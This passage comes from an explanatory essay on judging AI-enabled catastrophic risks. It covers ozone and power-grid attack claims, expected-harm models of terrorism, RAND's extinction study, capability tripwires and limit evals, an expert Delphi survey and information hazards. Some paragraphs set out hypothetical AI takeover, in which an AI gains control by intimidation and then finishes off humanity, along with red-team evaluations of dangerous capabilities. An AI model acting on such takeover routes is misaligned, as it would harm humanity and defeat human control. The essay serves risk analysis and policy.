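| Plausibility | Chatbots can explain the chemistry, but every known method needs heavy industry | AI agents have taken over simulated networks and disrupted small simulated processes, but have not caused lasting damage across a grid |
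| Performance | Nobody has published a test | One trial found mostly insignificant uplift from 2025 models in complete attacks on test systems, and newer models are much stronger |
| Observed use | No known attempt, with or without AI | In Mexico, AI pointed an attacker towards a water company's control systems but failed to get in |

The ozone claim fails at the first stage, at least for known methods. Researchers could still run a safe performance test by asking teams with and without AI to plan a legal chemical plant. This would measure how much AI helps with engineering and logistics, but not whether a malicious group could raise the money or keep its purpose secret. Atmospheric monitoring, a form of observed-use evidence, would probably detect a large release of gas but not show whether the people responsible had used AI.

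The blackout claim is harder to judge because it depends on how close a demonstration must come to a real attack before the attack counts as plausible. An agent that overheats a simulated tank will impress analysts who think the difficult part is getting into the controls, but not those who think it is defeating the repair crews. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that there is no standard threshold for plausibility, so analysts can use the framework to organise this disagreement but not to settle it.

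They also acknowledge that researchers can only test a misuse that somebody has thought of. They suggest finding candidates by asking experts, studying past incidents, consulting lists of risks, noting what worries policymakers and looking for weak points in important systems. Most of these methods start from what people already know or fear, so analysts could miss a novel route at all three stages.

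### Breaking expected harm into parts

Even a well-tested claim about what AI can do is not enough to estimate how much harm to expect. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying attempt rate, success rate and severity. They mainly ask whether more civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war would make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI improves.

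They consider three ways this could happen and rate the chance that each quantity will rise. The ratings use the vocabulary of British intelligence analysts, in which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90.

| Pathway, as AI advances | More attempts | More success | More severe | Confidence in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
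| Skills and weapons spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

The case for the first pathway is that wars teach tacit knowledge, such as how to fly a drone under fire. Kempkey and colleagues cite the rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. They caution that this increase came before the reports that cartel members had gone to Ukraine for training. They also note that human skill, rather than AI, has spread from war zones so far.

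Another attraction of AI-assisted planning for a terrorist is that an AI system can answer questions and adapt its advice much as a human mentor can, without adding a person to the plot who may be an informer. The idea that AI will help groups work together is more speculative. Iran needed four decades of training, funding and personal contact to build its network of allied armed groups. AI might shorten such a process, but it has not done so in any known case.

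These ratings are easy to misread because they concern the direction of change and not its size. If all three quantities rose by 10 per cent, expected harm would rise by a third:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33

If all three doubled, it would be eight times as high:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Exactly the same ratings could describe either future. A government might reasonably ignore the first and reorganise its police forces to prevent the second.

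The quantities may also affect one another. Suppose that ten capable groups attempt an attack each decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, so that one attack succeeds on average. AI then encourages 90 less capable groups to try, each with a 1 per cent chance. (These numbers are invented.) The expected number of successes becomes

10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9

An analyst who multiplied the new number of attempts by the old success rate would expect ten successes instead of about two. The model is still correct with the new average success rate of 1.9 per cent, but that rate is hard to estimate before the newcomers have tried.

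Kempkey and colleagues assume that armed groups will gain access to sufficiently capable AI but do not predict when. They leave out interactions between the pathways, which might make the total too low, and warn that they may have counted the spread of AI more than once, which might make it too high. They conclude that more conflict is likely to increase the expected harm from terrorism, but that the effect could be smaller than they think or much larger, especially in biology.

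With so much uncertainty, the model is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for settling the disagreement. Disagreements about a deliberate attack on the ozone layer are mostly about the chance of success, since everyone accepts that a severe loss of ozone would be terrible. Many attacks on power grids might succeed in some sense, and people disagree about whether the outage would last an afternoon or a month.

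### Trying to describe the worst case

For RAND's 2025 study of extinction, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. They examined whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would want to, and they avoided probabilities. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, and that his team doubted the value of such figures for policy.

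They chose three familiar threats: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and widely scattered. They considered engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, although communities that isolated themselves would be a serious obstacle. Climate change was a plausible extinction threat only in the extreme case of malicious geoengineering. In every scenario, the AI would need to control the relevant physical systems and persuade people to help it, in addition to having the motive, secrecy and independence from human support mentioned earlier. Vermeer concluded overall that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, but that it was "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

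This method lets critics dispute each step. A biologist who thinks that isolated communities would not survive can explain why, whereas a forecaster's estimate of 4 per cent gives critics little to respond to. However, while one convincing route to extinction would refute RAND's hypothesis that nobody could describe one, failing to find one would show only that three people had looked at three threats without success.

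Critics who specialise in existential risk made the related objection that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would restrict itself to the three methods the researchers had considered. They argued that it is difficult to predict the plans of something much cleverer than oneself, just as a weak chess player cannot list the moves by which a grandmaster will win. The critics are right that RAND's search was limited, but they do not identify a method it missed. If they can always appeal to a method that no human can imagine, no study could ever count against them. A very advanced AI would also still face physical constraints on attacking the atmosphere or a power grid.

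The same critics argued that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. They pointed out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, in a country of some 9 million:

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent

Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to finish off humanity. The general point is sound, since conquerors seldom need to exterminate a population. The percentage is misleading, however, because it leaves out most of the force that made the Dutch give up. They were also facing a German army that had already invaded and was winning. In RAND's defense, it set out to study ways of killing everyone, not ways of seizing power, but assessing the total risk of extinction requires both.

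The objection about unforeseen methods applies directly to people who use AI to cause mass harm, because it restates premise 3, that AI might give a human attacker an idea no analyst has considered. The objection about control applies less well. A state might use AI to frighten another country into submission, but a terrorist cell that blacked out a city would not then govern it. RAND's study also offers little reassurance about lesser attacks, because a scenario that killed most of humanity would have failed the team's test if enough people survived to rebuild.

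Some researchers are looking for measures that depend less on imagining particular disasters. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on the extinction study, derive three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. In principle, such indicators might show that a system is becoming fragile before anyone knows what would break it, but a power company could not use them to decide which attack to prepare for.

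### Deciding which dangers justify costly precautions

AI companies have to decide whether to release their models before these arguments are settled. One approach is an "if-then commitment", a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the capability that triggers such a promise a tripwire. He wrote the paper as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the companies that would have to pay for the safeguards.

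Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire:

1. It is connected to a plausible threat model.
2. Reducing the risk might require difficult safeguards. (If the remedy is cheap, a company should just adopt it.)
3. The potential damage is very high without those safeguards.
4. The description is precise enough to guide a demanding test.
5. The capability might emerge fairly soon.

For the third criterion, he looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but still meaningful likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. The two can be equivalent in expected damage. For example, a 10 per cent chance of $10 billion of damage and a 1 per cent chance of $100 billion both give an expected damage of $1 billion.

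Two of his six proposed tripwires concern cyberattacks. One is the ability to bring a moderately funded state programme up to the level of the best intelligence services, particularly for stealing AI models or disabling critical infrastructure on a large scale. The other is the ability to discover or exploit valuable software flaws dramatically faster. He thinks both might justify heavy investment in safeguards, but that the case for very high damage is "probably not as strong" as for some other risks, such as biological weapons.

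Past incidents are consistent with his caution. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to Karnofsky, which only just reaches his lower threshold. WannaCry, another program, disrupted British hospitals that year at a cost of £92 million, according to Bales, about a hundredth of the NotPetya estimate. The official estimate of the accidental 2003 blackout's cost to the United States does not exceed Karnofsky's lower threshold either. An outage lasting weeks would presumably cost far more, but no attack has caused one, so the cost can't be estimated from past attacks.

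Karnofsky wrote before the models of 2026 solved the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. Those results make it much more plausible that the cyber capabilities he described could arrive soon. They bear less on his doubts about damage, because damage also depends on backup equipment, repair crews and how quickly software companies fix the flaws.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with what he calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For cyberattacks, professionals would use the model to attack consenting organisations, then tell them how they got in. For advanced chemical and biological weapons, people with some expertise would use AI to attempt harmless tasks that normally require the best specialists. He mentions the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. If a model passed a limit eval, no remaining practical test could rule out the danger, and he argues that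 companies should then assume a strong possibility that it is real.

Deliberate ozone depletion would make a poor tripwire by these standards. The damage could easily exceed $100 billion, but nobody has published a plausible threat model for a small group, and it is hard to think of a test that resembles the real task. This does not prove that the danger is small, because the criteria favour threats that analysts already understand well enough to test. That is a practical necessity for a company, but it means the criteria tend to miss novel routes.

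The frameworks AI companies had published by December 2024 had a similar gap. Karnofsky knew of no major effort to set tripwires or test for dangerous capabilities outside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and AI's ability to act autonomously or carry out AI research. The passage he quotes from Google's framework concerned "known biothreats". OpenAI's framework included a "novel threat vector", but within its category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's wording was the broadest and covered "enabling new methods of attack" in general, although the company planned to begin with biological weapons.

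The first generation of frameworks therefore covered cyberattacks on infrastructure but had no separate category for attacks on the atmosphere. Anthropic's general language could have covered these, but a broad phrase offers little protection unless someone also designs a test. Companies revise these documents, so the quotations are evidence only about that first generation.

Karnofsky offers a partial solution, though not with environmental attacks in mind. He suggests that AI may be able to do AI research before it can do research in general, because companies are actively trying to automate their own work and because AI research needs little physical presence. A model that crossed this tripwire would be an early warning that AI might soon make discoveries in other fields. But the features that make AI research a good early warning also make it unlike research on the atmosphere, where experiments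 are slow and some are impossible. The warning might arrive long before the danger, and analysts would still not know where to look for it.

### What a survey of experts can establish

When analysts lack direct evidence, they often ask experts for numerical estimates. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 specialists to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

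The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before. Their average estimate for "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes AI systems able to help develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, was 21.5 per cent. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, they still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance, including "weapons and cyberattacks" and "environmental harm".

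The last of these is not an estimate of the chance that someone will attack the environment, because the study put harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under "weapons and cyberattacks". A deliberate attack on the ozone layer would belong there, together with malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. The average does not show how much of the 10 per cent or more comes from any one of these, and quite possibly none of the experts was thinking about ozone.

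The definition of a catastrophe is broad too. It covers more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who expected an expensive computer failure could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a plague. The authors acknowledge that participants may have imagined different ways of reaching the threshold, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10 per cent.

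Simple arithmetic also shows why nobody should treat the 24 figures as separate odds. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85 per cent. If the categories all described the same few disasters, the total would be no higher than the figure for the likeliest category. The real overlap is somewhere in between, since an AI that helped someone design a weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The survey does not say how large it is.

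The paper presents its results as a summary of what experts believe, not as frequencies checked against events. Delphi rounds can clear up misunderstandings and expose participants to arguments they had missed, but they cannot produce evidence that no participant has. Long-term forecasts also have a discouraging record. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 such forecasts, drawn from 16 papers, in which most of the papers were right less than half the time. They also give an example in which AI progress on a set of mathematics problems ran well ahead of experts' predictions.

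The survey shows that people who study AI commonly worry about AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and that most of them do not expect ordinary safeguards to remove the danger. This is a good reason to fund better research, but it is weak evidence that any particular attack is plausible. A specialist in atmospheric chemistry or power engineering could know more about the two main examples than the whole panel.

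### How much to publish

Better research would create an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. To show convincingly that an attack is plausible, an analyst may have to explain how it would work, and publishing that explanation could help someone carry it out.

Testing can be hazardous even before publication. A red team may train a model to be dangerous in order to find out how dangerous it could become. Goldstein and Sastry compare this to experiments in which biologists make a germ more harmful to study it, because either could escape or be stolen. Letting more outsiders take part raises the chance of discovering a serious misuse, but also the chance that one of them will share access with the wrong person.

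Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking an analysis, a drawback that is easy to overlook. Outsiders still cannot judge the Nth Country design, because the full evaluation remains classified almost sixty years later. Karnofsky wrote that none of the threat modelling behind his tripwires had yet appeared as an in-depth public report. If a company says its unpublished analysis shows a model to be safe, the public has to trust an organisation that wants to sell the model. If it says the analysis shows a terrible danger, sceptics may suspect it of exaggerating its product's power or trying to burden smaller competitors with regulation, and it would struggle to dispel either suspicion without releasing the details.

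Goldstein and Sastry discuss several ways to divide the work. A company's own staff know its models best, but may feel pressure not to delay a product. Outside contractors bring other expertise, but often have to sign agreements that could discourage them from speaking publicly if the company misrepresents their findings. An independent body, such as a government safety institute, could choose the testers, set rules for sensitive findings and decide what the public needs to know. This last option seems best for the most dangerous subjects, provided the body has enough money and expertise to disagree with the companies.

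A body of this kind could publish its method, its conclusion and the reasons for its confidence, while showing the dangerous details only to a few reviewers. Some of those reviewers would need to be inclined to doubt the conclusion. A small group of specialists who share an assumption can easily miss a mistake, as the designers of the Castle Bravo test did, and secrecy excludes outsiders who might notice it.

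How much analysts withhold should also depend on whether anyone can fix the weakness. A researcher who finds a flaw in a power company's software can report it privately and publish once it is fixed. But if an analyst discovered a cheap way to damage the stratosphere, nobody could remove the weakness. The main defence would be to restrict the materials or equipment the method required, and governments would struggle to do that worldwide without telling many people why.
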